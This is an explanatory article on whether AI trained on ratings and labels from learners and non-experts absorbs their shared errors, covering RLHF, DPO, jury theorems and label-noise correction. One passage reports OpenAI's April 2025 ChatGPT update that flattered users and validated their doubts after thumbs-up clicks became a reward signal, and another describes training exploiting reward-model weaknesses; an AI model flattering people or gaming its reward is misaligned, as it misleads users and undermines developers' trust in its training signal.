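# Training AI on feedback from learners and non-experts: can it avoid absorbing their errors?

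## What learners' feedback is and how it reaches a model

Developers train AI systems partly on human feedback, which consists of the labels, ratings, comparisons and corrections that people give on a model's answers or on each other's work. An annotator is anyone whose feedback becomes training data. Some annotators are experts, but many are non-experts, who lack specialist knowledge of the task. Non-experts include learners, who are still studying the subject they give feedback on. Learners make honest mistakes, and a model trained on their feedback can copy those mistakes. The model can also become more accurate than the learners, because training combines many judgements and a large model already has knowledge from other sources. The outcome depends largely on the kind of mistakes learners make and how the developer handles them.

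### From a click to a change in the model

About a thousand students a semester take an introductory programming course at the University of California, Berkeley. When a student's code fails a test, an AI tutor that runs on GPT-4 writes a short explanation of what to fix. The student may then rate the explanation on a five-point scale, from "helpful, all fixed" down to "misleading or wrong feedback". Niousha, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *The Missing Evaluation Axis*, studied 10,235 submissions from two semesters and had ratings for about 38% of them. To choose the lowest rating, a student has to recognise that the explanation is wrong, which is harder for the beginners who most need a tutor.

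Suppose a student's loop stops one step too early and an AI tutor blames the wrong line. The explanation reads clearly, so the student clicks "helpful, not all fixed". Niousha and colleagues used such ratings only to check their own measures of tutoring quality, recording the top two grades as 1 and the rest as 0. But a developer could train a model on the same scores. The wrong explanation would be scored 1, and training would make the model more likely to give similar explanations for similar bugs.

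Clicks from ordinary users, whatever they know about the subject, have already been used to train a major chatbot. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company first trains ChatGPT to imitate ideal responses. It then has the model write responses to prompts, scores them with several reward signals, and updates the model to make high-scoring responses more likely. In April 2025, an update added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks as another reward signal. The updated model flattered people and validated their doubts and impulses, and OpenAI began to withdraw it three days after launch. OpenAI judged that several changes had together weakened its primary reward signal, so the episode does not show how much the clicks alone contributed.

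### The forms of feedback and where learners give them

A label is a verdict on one item, such as "correct" on a classmate's proof. An example answer is a full solution for the model to imitate. In a preference comparison, the annotator judges which of two answers is better. Comparisons are appealing because, as Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) explain in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, people often find it much easier to choose between two responses than to write an ideal one. Star ratings and thumbs-up or thumbs-down votes grade each answer on its own, so one student may give four stars where another would give three.

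Corrections in conversation are the least tidy form of feedback. A user tells the chatbot that its answer should have been 50, the chatbot revises it, and the user moves on. A developer can turn that exchange into an example answer, or into a comparison that ranks the revised reply above the original. If the user was wrong, both preserve the error, and the transcript looks like a successful correction.

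Sources of learners' feedback include tutoring systems, peer grading and learnersourcing. In peer grading, students score each other's work, usually against a rubric, and researchers have built statistical models of how reliable each grader is. In learnersourcing, students create study material for one another. *Learnersourcing in the Age of AI* (Khosravi, Denny and colleagues, 2023) describes two systems for this, PeerWise, which dates from 2008, and RiPPLE, from 2019. Multiple-choice questions are the most common material, though students have also written hints, worked solutions and explanations of programming misconceptions. A single question can yield several kinds of training data, because its author marks one option as correct and may add an explanation, and classmates then rate the result.

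Khosravi and colleagues report that much of this student-made material is good enough to help others learn, but that poor items make learning less efficient and experts cannot check everything by hand. They also cite other researchers' suggestion that data from such activities could train models to judge the quality of these resources and recommend them. Learners' mistakes about quality would then influence what later learners study.

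Learnersourcing draws on a cohort studying a common subject, often with the same lectures and textbook. Its members therefore have more opportunity to pick up the same wrong idea than ordinary crowdworkers, who come from a large, loosely defined pool and rarely use what they help to make.

General chatbots are the largest source by far. ChatGPT had 1.2 billion users by October 2026, according to OpenAI's *Helping teens learn, plan, and shape the future of AI*. In *How People Use ChatGPT*, Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025) sorted a sample of conversations by topic and found that about 10% of messages involved tutoring or teaching. These messages were part of a wider category, practical guidance, which made up about 28% of messages.

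That wider category, practical guidance, has barely changed as a share of use. *Writing drops from 34% to 21% of ChatGPT requests since July 2024* (Rijo, 2026) uses OpenAI's newer data files and reports that practical guidance made up 28.1% of consumer requests in September 2026. If tutoring's share of the category has also held steady, tutoring is still about a tenth of use. The true share is probably higher, because the sample excludes everyone under 18. It also excludes people who have opted out of training, so it roughly matches the population whose messages could become training data. OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026) covers only individual plans, so chats on institution-managed accounts are missing too.

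Anthropic (2026) classified 12% of conversations with the chatbot Claude in a week of February 2026 as coursework, down from 19% the previous November. Winter breaks explain some of the fall, and an influx of casual users probably explains more. In a June report, Anthropic (2026) found that coursework conversations most often produce documents and reports (21%) or explanations (20%). People who need an explanation are badly placed to check it. These figures measure use, but only some conversations end in a rating, and learners may give ratings more or less often than other people.

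### Scattered error, personal bias and shared error

Ask ten learners to work out 6 + 4 × 5. The answer is 26, because multiplication comes before addition. Anyone who simply works from left to right gets 50. Here are three invented groups of ten:

| Kind of error | The ten answers | Mean | Most common answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scattered error | 26 four times; 23, 24, 25, 27, 28, 29 | 26.0 | 26 |
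| Personal bias | 26 nine times; 30 | 26.4 | 26 |
| Shared error | 26 four times; 50 six times | 40.4 | 50 |

Scattered errors differ from person to person. Six of the ten learners in the top row are wrong, but their answers fall on both sides of 26 and no two are the same, so the mean and the most common answer are both still correct.

Personal bias is one annotator's steady tendency to err in one direction. The learner who wrote 30, for example, rounds every result up to the next ten. On a single question this looks like any other slip, but over twenty questions the answers would never be too low. One biased person among ten does little harm to the pooled answer, but the harm grows when that person supplies many of the ratings or an item's only rating. In the second of the two Berkeley semesters, 639 students gave 2,915 ratings, an average of between four and five each, so a generous student's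 bias typically entered the data several times.

Shared error is a mistake that many annotators make in the same way. The top and bottom rows have the same noise rate, which is the probability (here 60%) that a recorded answer differs from the correct one, but only the bottom row's pooled answer is wrong. Asking more people from the same population would make that wrong answer look far better supported, since a thousand learners would choose 50 by roughly 600 votes to 400, compared with the original ten.

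### How training turns judgements into behaviour

Liu and colleagues describe the usual sequence, which starts with a language model pretrained on a large body of text to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word).

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains that model to reproduce example answers by raising the probability of each token in them. If the answers contain errors, the model is trained to reproduce those too. If six in ten worked solutions end in 50, and the model has no other information, the best fit to the data gives 50 a probability of 0.6. A user who always takes the model's most probable answer will get 50 every time.

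Next, the developer fits a reward model, which scores answers, to preference comparisons. The standard link between scores and choices is a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Write r(A) for the score of answer A. Then the probability that an annotator prefers A to B is

P(A over B) = exp(r(A)) / [exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))] = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)).

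When two answers have equal scores, each has a probability of one half of being preferred, and a lead of one point raises the higher-scoring answer's probability to 73%. Only the difference between scores matters, so adding the same number to every score changes nothing. Fitting the reward model means finding the scores that make the recorded choices most probable. When many people compare the same two answers, the best-fitting lead of one answer over the other is the natural logarithm of the ratio of their votes.

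The same learners now compare two AI explanations, one ending in the correct answer, 26, and the other in 50. In the group with scattered errors, four learners know the answer and the other six, who had arrived at neither number, guess. On average, 26 wins seven votes to three and leads by ln(7/3), about 0.85. In the group with the shared error, 50 wins six to four and leads by ln(6/4), about 0.41. Guessing shrinks the right answer's lead, while a common misconception can reverse it. The formula gives the same result whether a six-to-four vote comes from a misconception or from a choice between two answers of nearly equal merit.

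In practice, each chatbot reply usually gets a rating from one person. The reward model then pools these ratings. It is typically a language model with its last layer replaced by a single numerical output. It gives similar scores to similar answers, so the Berkeley student's click would affect the scores of explanations given to other students.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) then trains the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. Left to itself, this process can drift into exploiting the reward model's weaknesses, so developers subtract a penalty. With π for the model in training and π₀ for a reference model, usually the one that came out of SFT, the aim is to maximise

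average score − τ × KL(π ‖ π₀).

KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far the model's probabilities have moved from those of the reference model, and τ sets how strongly training penalizes that movement. The optimal model gives each answer a probability proportional to π₀(answer) × exp(score / τ).

A small τ strongly amplifies the majority vote. With τ = 0.1 and a reference model that gives 26 and 50 equally often, the ideal RLHF solution answers 26 more than 99.9% of the time after the seven-to-three vote for 26. That makes it far more accurate than the learners who trained it. After the six-to-four vote for 50, it answers 50 about 98% of the time. With that same vote, even a reference model that answered correctly nine times in ten would end up wrong more than 86% of the time. With τ = 1 and an even starting point, the model would give the wrong answer 60% of the time, matching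 the vote. Real training stops short of the ideal solution, and a real reward model also draws on comparisons about other sums, so these numbers illustrate the mechanism and are not a forecast. Researchers call it overoptimization when training raises an imperfect score while real quality falls.

Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, does without a separate reward model. It takes the ideal solution above and solves it for the score, which comes out as τ × log(π(answer) / π₀(answer)) plus a constant that is the same for every answer to a given prompt. Because the Bradley-Terry formula uses only differences, the constant drops out, and the developer can fit the language model straight to the comparisons:

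P(A over B) = σ(τ × log[π(A) / π₀(A)] − τ × log[π(B) / π₀(B)]).

A perfect fit to the six-to-four vote gives the same 98%. But with RLHF, a developer can test the reward model on questions with known answers and repair it before using it to train the language model. With DPO, the learners' comparisons train the language model directly, so the developer has to make any repair in the data or the training formula.

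Researchers have proposed six broad ways to keep learners' errors out of the finished model:

- Pool the answers of many learners, so that their separate mistakes cancel.
- Correct for the errors mathematically, by working out how often labels are wrong and building that rate into training.
- Weigh annotators by their reliability, meaning how closely each one's answers track the correct ones.
- Rely on the model, because a capable one already knows enough from pretraining that flawed labels can bring out abilities which the annotators lack.
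- Buy some trusted labels, which an expert, a test or a proof has shown to be correct, because agreement among learners cannot expose a mistake that they share.
- Improve the feedback at its source, by asking learners questions that they can answer well and giving them help while they judge.

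## The view that pooling many learners cancels their errors

The simplest way to handle learners' mistakes is to ask several learners the same question and keep the most common answer. People who favour this approach argue that most questions have one right answer and many wrong ones, so learners who know the material will agree, while those who make mistakes will mostly give different wrong answers. No single learner has to be reliable, and the developer does not need to know who was wrong. Learners are also far more numerous than experts, so ten of their answers may cost less than one expert's.

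### Condorcet's jury theorem

The mathematics behind this view dates from 1785, when the French philosopher and mathematician Condorcet analysed majority votes between a correct option and an incorrect one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) gives the modern statement. If each voter has the same probability of being right, that probability is above one half, and the voters are right or wrong independently of each other, then the probability that the majority is right rises with the (odd) number of voters and approaches 1.

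Take three voters who are each right 60% of the time. All three are right with probability 0.6³ = 0.216, and exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 0.432. The majority is therefore right 64.8% of the time, a little more often than any one voter. For n voters, the same sum runs over every way of getting more than half the votes right:

P(correct majority) = Σ C(n, k) × pᵏ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, for all k greater than n/2,

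where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k voters out of n. List and Goodin (2001), in *Epistemic Democracy*, worked this out for larger groups at the same 60%. The majority is right 75% of the time with 11 voters, 93% with 51 and 98% with 101. On average about 61 of the 101 voters are right, and the standard deviation is about five votes, so a wrong majority requires a shortfall of two standard deviations.

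When each voter is right only 40% of the time, the result reverses. A majority of 101 such voters is right about 2% of the time, and adding voters lowers that figure further. A developer would do better to ask just one voter, even though that voter would be wrong 60% of the time.

### What correlation does to a large group

Learners can fail the independence condition without speaking to each other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that voters who share evidence, concepts or working conditions tend to be right or wrong together. If a textbook explains a topic badly, for example, when one student gets it wrong, classmates are more likely to have got it wrong too.

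Let r be the correlation between any two voters' being right, where 0 means that they are unrelated and 1 means that they are always right or wrong together. The share of n voters who are right then has the variance

[p(1 − p) / n] × [1 + (n − 1)r].

With independent voters the second bracket equals 1. Correlation enlarges it, so the result varies as much as it would in a smaller independent group. The size of that smaller group is the effective number of voters:

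effective number = n / [1 + (n − 1)r].

A hundred voters with a correlation of 0.1 count as 100/10.9, or about nine. Another 900 such voters would raise the effective number only to 9.9, and no number of them could raise it above 1/r, which is 10. Ten learners with unrelated mistakes therefore count for slightly more than a thousand whose mistakes correlate at 0.1. Nine independent voters who are each right 60% of the time produce a correct majority about 73% of the time, well short of 98%. The conversion is exact for the variance but only approximate for the chance of a correct majority. *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* (Clemen and Winkler, 1985) reaches the same general conclusion about numerical estimates: a set of dependent sources carries as much information as a smaller set of independent ones.

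A class's average accuracy can also hide questions that most students get wrong. In a hypothetical course, students answer 60% of questions correctly overall. On three quarters of the questions, 75% of students are right, but on the remaining quarter, which the lecturer taught badly, only 15% are. The majority vote of a large enough class will be right on nearly all of the well-taught questions and wrong on nearly all of the others, so its accuracy will settle at 75% however many students vote. For reasons like this, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy rejects Condorcet's conclusion that a huge group becomes infallible, but defends the more modest claim that larger groups tend to be more reliable.

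### Averaging ratings

When learners give stars or marks, a developer can average them. The gain from averaging follows an exact identity:

(error of the average)² = average of the individual squared errors − variance of the individual answers.

Averaging removes the part of the error on which people differ and leaves the part they share. When the ten learners with scattered errors worked out 6 + 4 × 5, their average squared error and variance were both 2.8, so their mean was exactly right. In the group where six learners answered 50 instead of 26, the average squared error was 345.6 and the variance was 138.2. The difference, 207.4, is the square of the 14.4 by which the group's mean missed.

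In *Wisdom of crowds*, Reia and Fontanari (2020) tested how much averaging helps, using 8,650 sets of forecasts that professional economists had made for an American survey. The average forecast was better than every individual one in just 1.7% of cases, and better than most of them in 66.8%. They then replaced the economists with simulated forecasters whose answers varied just as much but centred on the truth. The average of the simulated forecasts was better than every individual one in 16.3% of cases, and better than most of them in 99.8%. They attribute the difference to bias in the real forecasts.

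Forecasting is a harsh test of pooling, because an unforeseen shock to the economy can make every forecast wrong in the same direction. Students marking a finished proof face no such shock. A supporter of pooling could also reply that the average still beat most of the economists two-thirds of the time, and that nobody knew beforehand which economist would do best.

### Paid non-experts and language data

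The claim that pooled non-experts can substitute for experts in labeling language data goes back to *Cheap and Fast — But is it Good?* (2008), in which Snow, O’Connor and colleagues used Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, to collect ten labels per item on five tasks. The 21,690 labels cost $25.82 in total.

One task was to rate 100 news headlines for six emotions and for how positive or negative they were overall. Snow and colleagues measured how closely the ratings correlated with those of a panel of experts. On average, four non-experts together matched a single expert. Two were enough for anger, disgust and sadness, but joy took seven and surprise nine. For fear, even ten non-experts (a correlation of 0.689) fell just short of one expert (0.711).

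In another task, workers decided which kind of president a passage referred to, such as a head of state or a company executive. The majority disagreed with the expert label on one of the 177 passages. They voted nine to one against that label, which had wrongly classified the president of Egypt as the head of a company. On a harder task, judging whether one sentence follows from another, ten workers reached 89.7% accuracy, while experts had agreed with each other 91% to 96% of the time.

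Snow and colleagues also trained a simple word-based model on the headline ratings and tested it on 900 other headlines. Its predictions had an average correlation with the experts' ratings of 0.137 when it was trained on one non-expert rating per headline, and 0.122 when it was trained on a single expert's ratings. The researchers suggested that a model trained on one expert's ratings picks up that expert's personal biases, whereas the non-expert ratings came from several people whose biases partly cancelled. Averaging ten non-experts raised the correlation to 0.191. All of these correlations are low, so the model was weak in every case.

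### Learners labelling a language they are studying

Most adults can tell whether a headline is sad, so Snow's workers were non-experts but hardly learners. Yoo, Putri and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Annotation*, recruited 36 people who were learning English, Korean or Indonesian, at basic, intermediate and advanced levels. The study used four tasks:

- Sentiment: decide whether a review is positive or negative.
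- Inference: decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither.
- Names: mark the people, places and other named things in a text.
- Reading: find the answer to a question in a passage.

Each learner worked on two of the tasks for six days and labelled 120 items in each. Half of the learners could use a dictionary, and the other half saw a machine translation beside the text. Three native speakers of each language labelled the same items.

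For every ten items, learners got 7.48 right on average and took about 6.7 minutes, while native speakers got 8.53 right and took about 4.1 minutes. Majority voting nearly closed the accuracy gap, with the learners' pooled labels wrong on an average of 21.5 items out of 120 and the native speakers' on about 19.

The averages conceal differences between levels. These are the numbers of correct answers out of ten:

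| Task | Basic | Intermediate | Advanced | Native speakers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | 6.96 | 8.26 | 8.43 | 9.00 |
| Inference | 6.96 | 6.38 | 6.64 | 7.59 |
| Names | 7.98 | 8.48 | 7.75 | 8.99 |
| Reading | 6.56 | 7.88 | 7.71 | 8.51 |

Beginners tended to fail on the more complex items, while intermediate and advanced learners did about equally well at every level of difficulty. Leaving out the beginners raises the learners' average to 7.66. On the inference task, however, beginners did best among the learners, and even native speakers struggled. Yoo and colleagues attribute this to ambiguity in the task. In one item, the first sentence describes people at a street corner in France and the second describes "some people" touring a factory, and it is unclear whether they are the same people.

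The sentiment task has only two possible answers, so its results allow a rough check on whether the learners' errors were independent. Learners were right about 79% of the time. If their errors had been independent, a vote among three learners would have got about 13 of 120 items wrong, and a vote among six about eight. In the experiment, votes among three got nearly 18 wrong, and votes among six got 16 wrong. Doubling the number of voters helped much less than Condorcet's formula predicts.

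Some of that excess comes from unreliable official labels, which Yoo and colleagues found explained most of the sentiment items that nearly all learners got wrong. But learners also misread some items in the same way. One Korean film review said that the story was difficult but the film was worth watching, in two short sentences with no full stop between them. The learners labelled it negative, while the native speakers correctly labelled it positive. Such items were rare, and no task had more than three that every learner got wrong.

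Dictionaries helped more than machine translation overall, with averages of 7.72 and 7.31. The advantage was largest in Indonesian (8.14 against 7.05), followed by Korean (7.77 against 7.11), but English learners did better with translations (7.84 against 7.21). Translation poses a particular risk for pooling because everyone who reads a bad translation gets the same wrong cue. On the Indonesian inference items, the majority vote was wrong 31 times among learners with dictionaries and 45 times among those with translations, who reached no majority on another 11 items. Weak English may have contributed, since the translations for Indonesian learners were in English.

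Finally, Yoo and colleagues tested whether a model could learn from such labels. They had too few real ones to train on, so they estimated how often learners gave each label to items of each true class, then generated labels in those proportions for 10,000 items from existing sentiment and inference datasets. Models trained on the simulated labels achieved 94.44% of the performance of models trained on the official ones. In English sentiment, for example, the model trained on simulated labels scored 89.1, compared with 89.6 for the one trained on official labels and 79.3 for one trained on machine-translated data from other languages.

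The simulation makes pooling look more effective than it would be with real data. It kept the rate at which learners mistook positive reviews for negative ones, but assigned those mistakes to reviews at random. In real data, the mistakes would cluster on reviews with slang, missing punctuation or unfamiliar idioms, and a model could learn the misreading as a rule. The 94% figure is good evidence that a model can tolerate scattered errors at the rate learners make them, but the simulation did not test errors that many learners share.

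### A chess model that outplayed its teachers

In the studies of Snow and Yoo, several people labelled every item. Chatbot replies usually get only one rating each, so there are no multiple ratings to combine. *Transcendence* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) showed that a model can do the pooling itself. The paper defines transcendence as a model outperforming every person who produced its training data.

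Three language models, each with 50 million parameters, were trained on games from Lichess, a free chess website. Each game was a string of moves written as text, and the models were trained only to predict the next symbol. The text didn't include the board, the rules or the players' ratings. One model trained only on games between players rated up to 1000, another on games between players rated up to 1300, and the third on games between players rated up to 1500.

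Imitation alone cannot produce transcendence, as Zhang and colleagues proved. Suppose that k players contribute equally in every kind of position. A model that imitates them perfectly plays each move as often as they do on average, so its expected result is the average of theirs:

R(model) = [R(player 1) + … + R(player k)] / k ≤ R(best player).

An average cannot exceed its largest member. To do better, the model has to choose moves with different probabilities from those it learned, which can be done by lowering the temperature. Temperature controls how strongly a model favours its most likely options. If the model has learned to play move y with probability q(y), then at temperature T it plays y with a probability proportional to exp(q(y)/T). As T approaches zero, the probability of playing the most likely move approaches 1, or is split equally if several moves tie.

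An example with two invented players shows why this amounts to a vote. In a certain position, each plays the good move 40% of the time. Otherwise the first player blunders with the queen and the second blunders with a rook. A perfect imitator of both plays the good move 40% of the time and each blunder 30% of the time, so it does no better than either player. But because the players make different blunders, the good move is the imitator's most likely move, and at a temperature of 0.01 it plays that move more than 99.9% of the time.

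Zhang and colleagues proved that a model sampled at a low enough temperature beats its best contributor if and only if it would also do so by always playing the most probable move. They identified two situations that meet this condition. In one, a single contributor knows the right answer but sometimes responds at random. In the other, each contributor is an expert in one area and guesses elsewhere, so the guesses spread out evenly and the expert's answer stands out. A class could resemble the second case if each student had mastered a different chapter.

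The experiments supported this for the two weaker groups of players. Zhang and colleagues had their models play 100 games against each of three levels of Stockfish, a strong chess program, and calculated ratings from the results. At a temperature of 0.001, the models trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both reached roughly 1500. At a temperature of 1, which is plain imitation, neither model surpassed the best players it was trained on.

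Most of the improvement came from a small number of positions. By Stockfish's estimate, lowering the temperature raised the first model's chance of winning by an average of about two percentage points per position, but by more than five in some. This fits the idea that weak players play reasonably until they blunder at a critical moment, and that different players make different blunders.

The third model did not surpass a rating of 1500. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the players it learned from were too alike. They measured how much players' moves varied in positions that came up more than 100 times in a million games, and found less variety in the data with the higher rating limits. They write that a 1000-rated player resembles a 1500-rated player who makes random errors, but a 1500-rated player does not resemble a 2000-rated player who does. Nearly all the players in the stronger group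 lack the same understanding, so a vote among them cannot supply it.

This explanation remains tentative. The measurements cover mainly openings and endgames, because most positions in the middle of a game occur only once. The two successful models also finished at about the same level, so 1500 could be near the limit for a model of that size that isn't given the board position.

A smaller experiment more closely resembles ordinary feedback. Zhang and colleagues gave five simulated annotators slightly different distortions of one correct rule, then had a randomly chosen annotator label each of 10,000 examples. A model trained on these single labels outperformed the best annotator when the distortions differed enough and the temperature was low. The model could pool the annotators' labels because the same rule applied to every example. A reward model pools single ratings in a similar way.

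### When pooling works

Condorcet's theorem covers only two options and requires voters who are usually right. With more options, learners can be wrong most of the time and still choose the correct answer as a group. List and Goodin proved that if each voter is more likely to choose the correct option than any other single option, the correct option is the most likely winner. With enough independent voters, it is almost certain to win.

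Suppose that on a multiple-choice question with five options, each learner has a 35% chance of picking the right answer, a 20% chance of picking the most popular wrong one and a 15% chance of picking each of the other three. With 101 learners, the right answer then gets the most votes about 97% of the time. Pooling is much less reliable when a wrong answer is nearly as popular as the right one. If there are three options, and the right answer attracts 40% of voters while the wrong ones attract 35% and 25%, the right answer wins only 69% of the time with 101 voters, and it takes about a thousand voters to reach 96%.

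Pooling cancels learners' errors only if the errors differ from one learner to the next and the correct answer is more common than any single wrong one. Each extra learner adds more when errors vary more, but the group still settles on the most common answer. The correct answer also has to be the most common one on each question, because a large lead on easy questions doesn't help with a question that most learners misunderstand.

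## The view that a known error rate can be corrected for

Researchers who study label noise (errors in training labels) have a method that can in principle recover the right answer even when most learners get it wrong. If a developer knows how often learners make each kind of mistake, the training formula can correct for those mistakes. The developer doesn't need to know which labels are wrong or who gave them, and needs only one label per item.

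Suppose learners mark classmates' proofs as correct or flawed. They reject 10% of the correct proofs, accept 30% of the flawed ones, and mark 60% as correct overall. If the true share of correct proofs is c, then 0.9c + 0.3(1 − c) = 0.6, so c is 0.5. The developer now knows that half the proofs are correct, but not which ones. The developer can correct the training formula by applying the same reasoning to each proof.

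### The transition matrix and the corrected loss

The learners' error rates form a noise transition matrix, usually written T. Each entry is the probability that an item of a given true class receives a given label:

| | Marked correct | Marked flawed |
|---|---|---|
| Truly correct | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Truly flawed | 0.3 | 0.7 |

Training works by lowering a loss, which is a penalty for poor predictions. The usual penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the recorded label. Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues (2013), in *Learning with Noisy Labels*, replaced it with a penalty whose average over the noisy labels equals the ordinary penalty on the true ones. Write L for the ordinary penalty and L* for the replacement. With the rates above, L* has to satisfy two equations, one for truly correct proofs and one for truly flawed ones:

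0.9 × L*(correct) + 0.1 × L*(flawed) = L(correct)

0.3 × L*(correct) + 0.7 × L*(flawed) = L(flawed)

If learners reject a share a of correct proofs and accept a share b of flawed ones, the general solution is

L*(correct) = [(1 − b) × L(correct) − a × L(flawed)] / (1 − a − b)

L*(flawed) = [(1 − a) × L(flawed) − b × L(correct)] / (1 − a − b).

For example, suppose a model gives a proof an 80% chance of being correct. The ordinary penalties are 0.223 for the label "correct" and 1.609 for "flawed", and the corrected penalties are −0.008 and 2.303. If the proof is correct, the average corrected penalty is 0.9 × (−0.008) + 0.1 × 2.303 = 0.223, the same as the ordinary penalty under a true label.

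The guarantee applies only to averages. Since some corrected penalties are negative, a flexible model can push the total below zero by memorising individual labels. *Unbiased Risk Estimators Can Mislead* (2020) links such negative totals to overfitting in a related problem, where each label names a class the item does not belong to.

Patrini, Rozza and colleagues (2016), in *Making Deep Neural Networks Robust to Label Noise*, extended the formula to any number of classes and called it backward correction. They also proposed forward correction, which uses the model's prediction about the proof to predict the learner's label. If the model gives the proof an 80% chance of being correct, a learner should mark it correct with probability 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.78, and training compares this with the recorded label. Given enough data and a flexible enough model, the best fit is the same as with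 true labels. The penalties are never negative, and when a model is certain a proof is correct but a learner wrongly rejects it, the penalty is at most −ln 0.1, or about 2.3.

Patrini and colleagues tested both methods on small photographs from ten classes. In five of the classes, they relabelled 60% of the images as a similar class, such as trucks as cars. A 32-layer network trained without correction was right 53.6% of the time. With the true matrix, backward correction raised accuracy to 74.3% and forward correction to 87.6%, close to the 90.1% the uncorrected network achieved on clean labels. Most of the labels in those five classes were wrong in the same way, so pooling more of them would not have helped. Correction can therefore repair a shared error if the developer knows the matrix.

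### Estimating the matrix

A developer can estimate T by having an expert check a sample of the labels. More ambitious methods use only the learners' labels.

One method uses anchor points, which are items that certainly belong to one class. Patrini and colleagues first train an ordinary network on the noisy labels. For each class, they find the item that the network most confidently assigns to it and assume the assignment is correct. The network's probabilities for that item become a row of T. For example, if the network gives the most clearly correct proof a 90% chance of being marked correct, the first row is 0.9 and 0.1. Learners probably make fewer mistakes on the clearest proofs, so the estimated error rates may be too low for ordinary proofs.

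Anchor points also fail when most learners share a mistake. Suppose learners judge answers to 6 + 4 × 5, and 60% of them accept 50 and reject the correct answer, 26, while the rest do the opposite. Learners are most likely to accept 50, so the method uses it as its example of a correct answer and estimates the noise rate at 40%, when it is 60%.

Patrini and colleagues ran a test with this structure, using photographs from 100 classes in groups of five and relabelling 60% of each class as the next class in its group. Forward correction scored 68.4% with the true matrix but 15.9% with the estimated one, slightly worse than the 17.1% without correction. The estimation method would pick the wrong anchors here however many images it had, though Patrini and colleagues suspected that the estimate was poor because there were too few images per class.

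*Confident Learning* (Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang, 2019) estimates the matrix by counting probable errors. For each item, a model trained on other items estimates the probability of each label. The threshold for a label is the model's average probability for that label across the items learners gave it to. An item counts as truly flawed if the model's probability for "flawed" reaches that label's threshold, whatever the learner wrote. If an item reaches several thresholds, it gets the most probable of those labels.

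Here is an invented example with 200 proofs, a threshold of 0.75 for "correct" and one of 0.65 for "flawed":

| | Counted as correct | Counted as flawed | Neither | Scaled: correct | Scaled: flawed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 120 marked correct | 72 | 18 | 30 | 96 | 24 |
| 80 marked flawed | 6 | 54 | 20 | 8 | 72 |

Scaling distributes the uncounted proofs in proportion to the counted ones, so the 72 in the first row becomes 72/90 × 120 = 96. By this estimate, 104 proofs are truly correct, of which learners rejected 8 (7.7%), and 96 are truly flawed, of which learners accepted 24 (25%). The developer can use these rates in a corrected loss. Northcutt and colleagues instead remove the items counted in a class that differs from their label (here 18 + 6) and give the remaining items more weight to compensate for those removed.

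They proved that the method finds the errors exactly under certain conditions. One is that annotators give each label more often to items that deserve it than to items of any other class. The learners who prefer 50 to 26 do not meet this condition. How well the method works also depends on the model's predictions. *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* (2021) compared the errors the method flagged in a standard set of photographs with those that people recognised, and found that they did not match.

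### Correcting preference comparisons

In a preference comparison, a learner can make only one kind of mistake, which is to choose the worse answer. The two error rates become a single noise rate, ε, and the divisor becomes 1 − 2ε. Ray Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, used this to correct DPO. If L(A over B) is DPO's ordinary penalty when the learner chose A, the corrected penalty is

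[(1 − ε) × L(A over B) − ε × L(B over A)] / (1 − 2ε).

Suppose A is the better answer and the model gives it an 80% chance of winning, so that the ordinary penalties are again 0.223 and 1.609. The corrected penalties depend on the noise rate:

| Noise rate | Weight on the recorded order | Weight on the reverse order | Penalty if the learner is right | Penalty if the learner is wrong | Standard deviation | Comparisons needed |
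|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.125 | −0.125 | 0.05 | 1.78 | 0.52 | 1.6 times as many |
| 30% | 1.75 | −0.75 | −0.82 | 2.65 | 1.59 | 6.25 times as many |
| 40% | 3 | −2 | −2.55 | 4.38 | 3.40 | 25 times as many |

The average penalty is 0.223 in every row, but individual penalties vary more widely as the error rate rises. The variance at 40% is about 43 times that at 10%. The last column uses Ray Chowdhury and colleagues' result that corrected training needs roughly 1/(1 − 2ε)² times as many comparisons as ordinary DPO needs with clean data. At 50% the divisor is zero and the formula is undefined, because the learners' choices are random and contain no information. Leaving out the division would keep the penalties small, but it would shrink the useful signal by the same factor.

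Ray Chowdhury and colleagues trained GPT-2 Large, an older language model, to write positive film reviews after flipping 40% of its training comparisons at random. A separate sentiment model scored the reviews. Ordinary DPO averaged 0.88 after 1,000 steps, while the corrected version averaged 0.99, the same as DPO trained on clean comparisons.

Random flips are an easy case because the better answer still tends to get the most votes. If a share s of learners prefers A and the assumed noise rate is ε, the corrected formula fits best when the model prefers A with probability (s − ε)/(1 − 2ε). With an assumed noise rate of 30%, the six-to-four vote for 50 becomes a 75% preference for 50. Any assumed rate between zero and one half strengthens the preference for the majority's answer, so when most learners share an error, the correction makes the model favor that error more.

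### Choosing the noise rate

The proofs assume the noise rate is known, but in practice Natarajan and colleagues, like Ray Chowdhury and colleagues, tune it by trying several values and keeping the one that does best on held-out data. If the held-out labels come from the same learners, they contain the errors those learners share, so good performance on them does not show that the rate is right.

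If the assumed error rate is too low, the correction leaves some of the noise in place, and if it is too high, the correction exaggerates real preferences. Suppose 70% of learners prefer A because it is slightly better, and none of them has made a mistake. Assuming a 10% error rate would change this to a 75% preference, and assuming 30% would change it to 100%.

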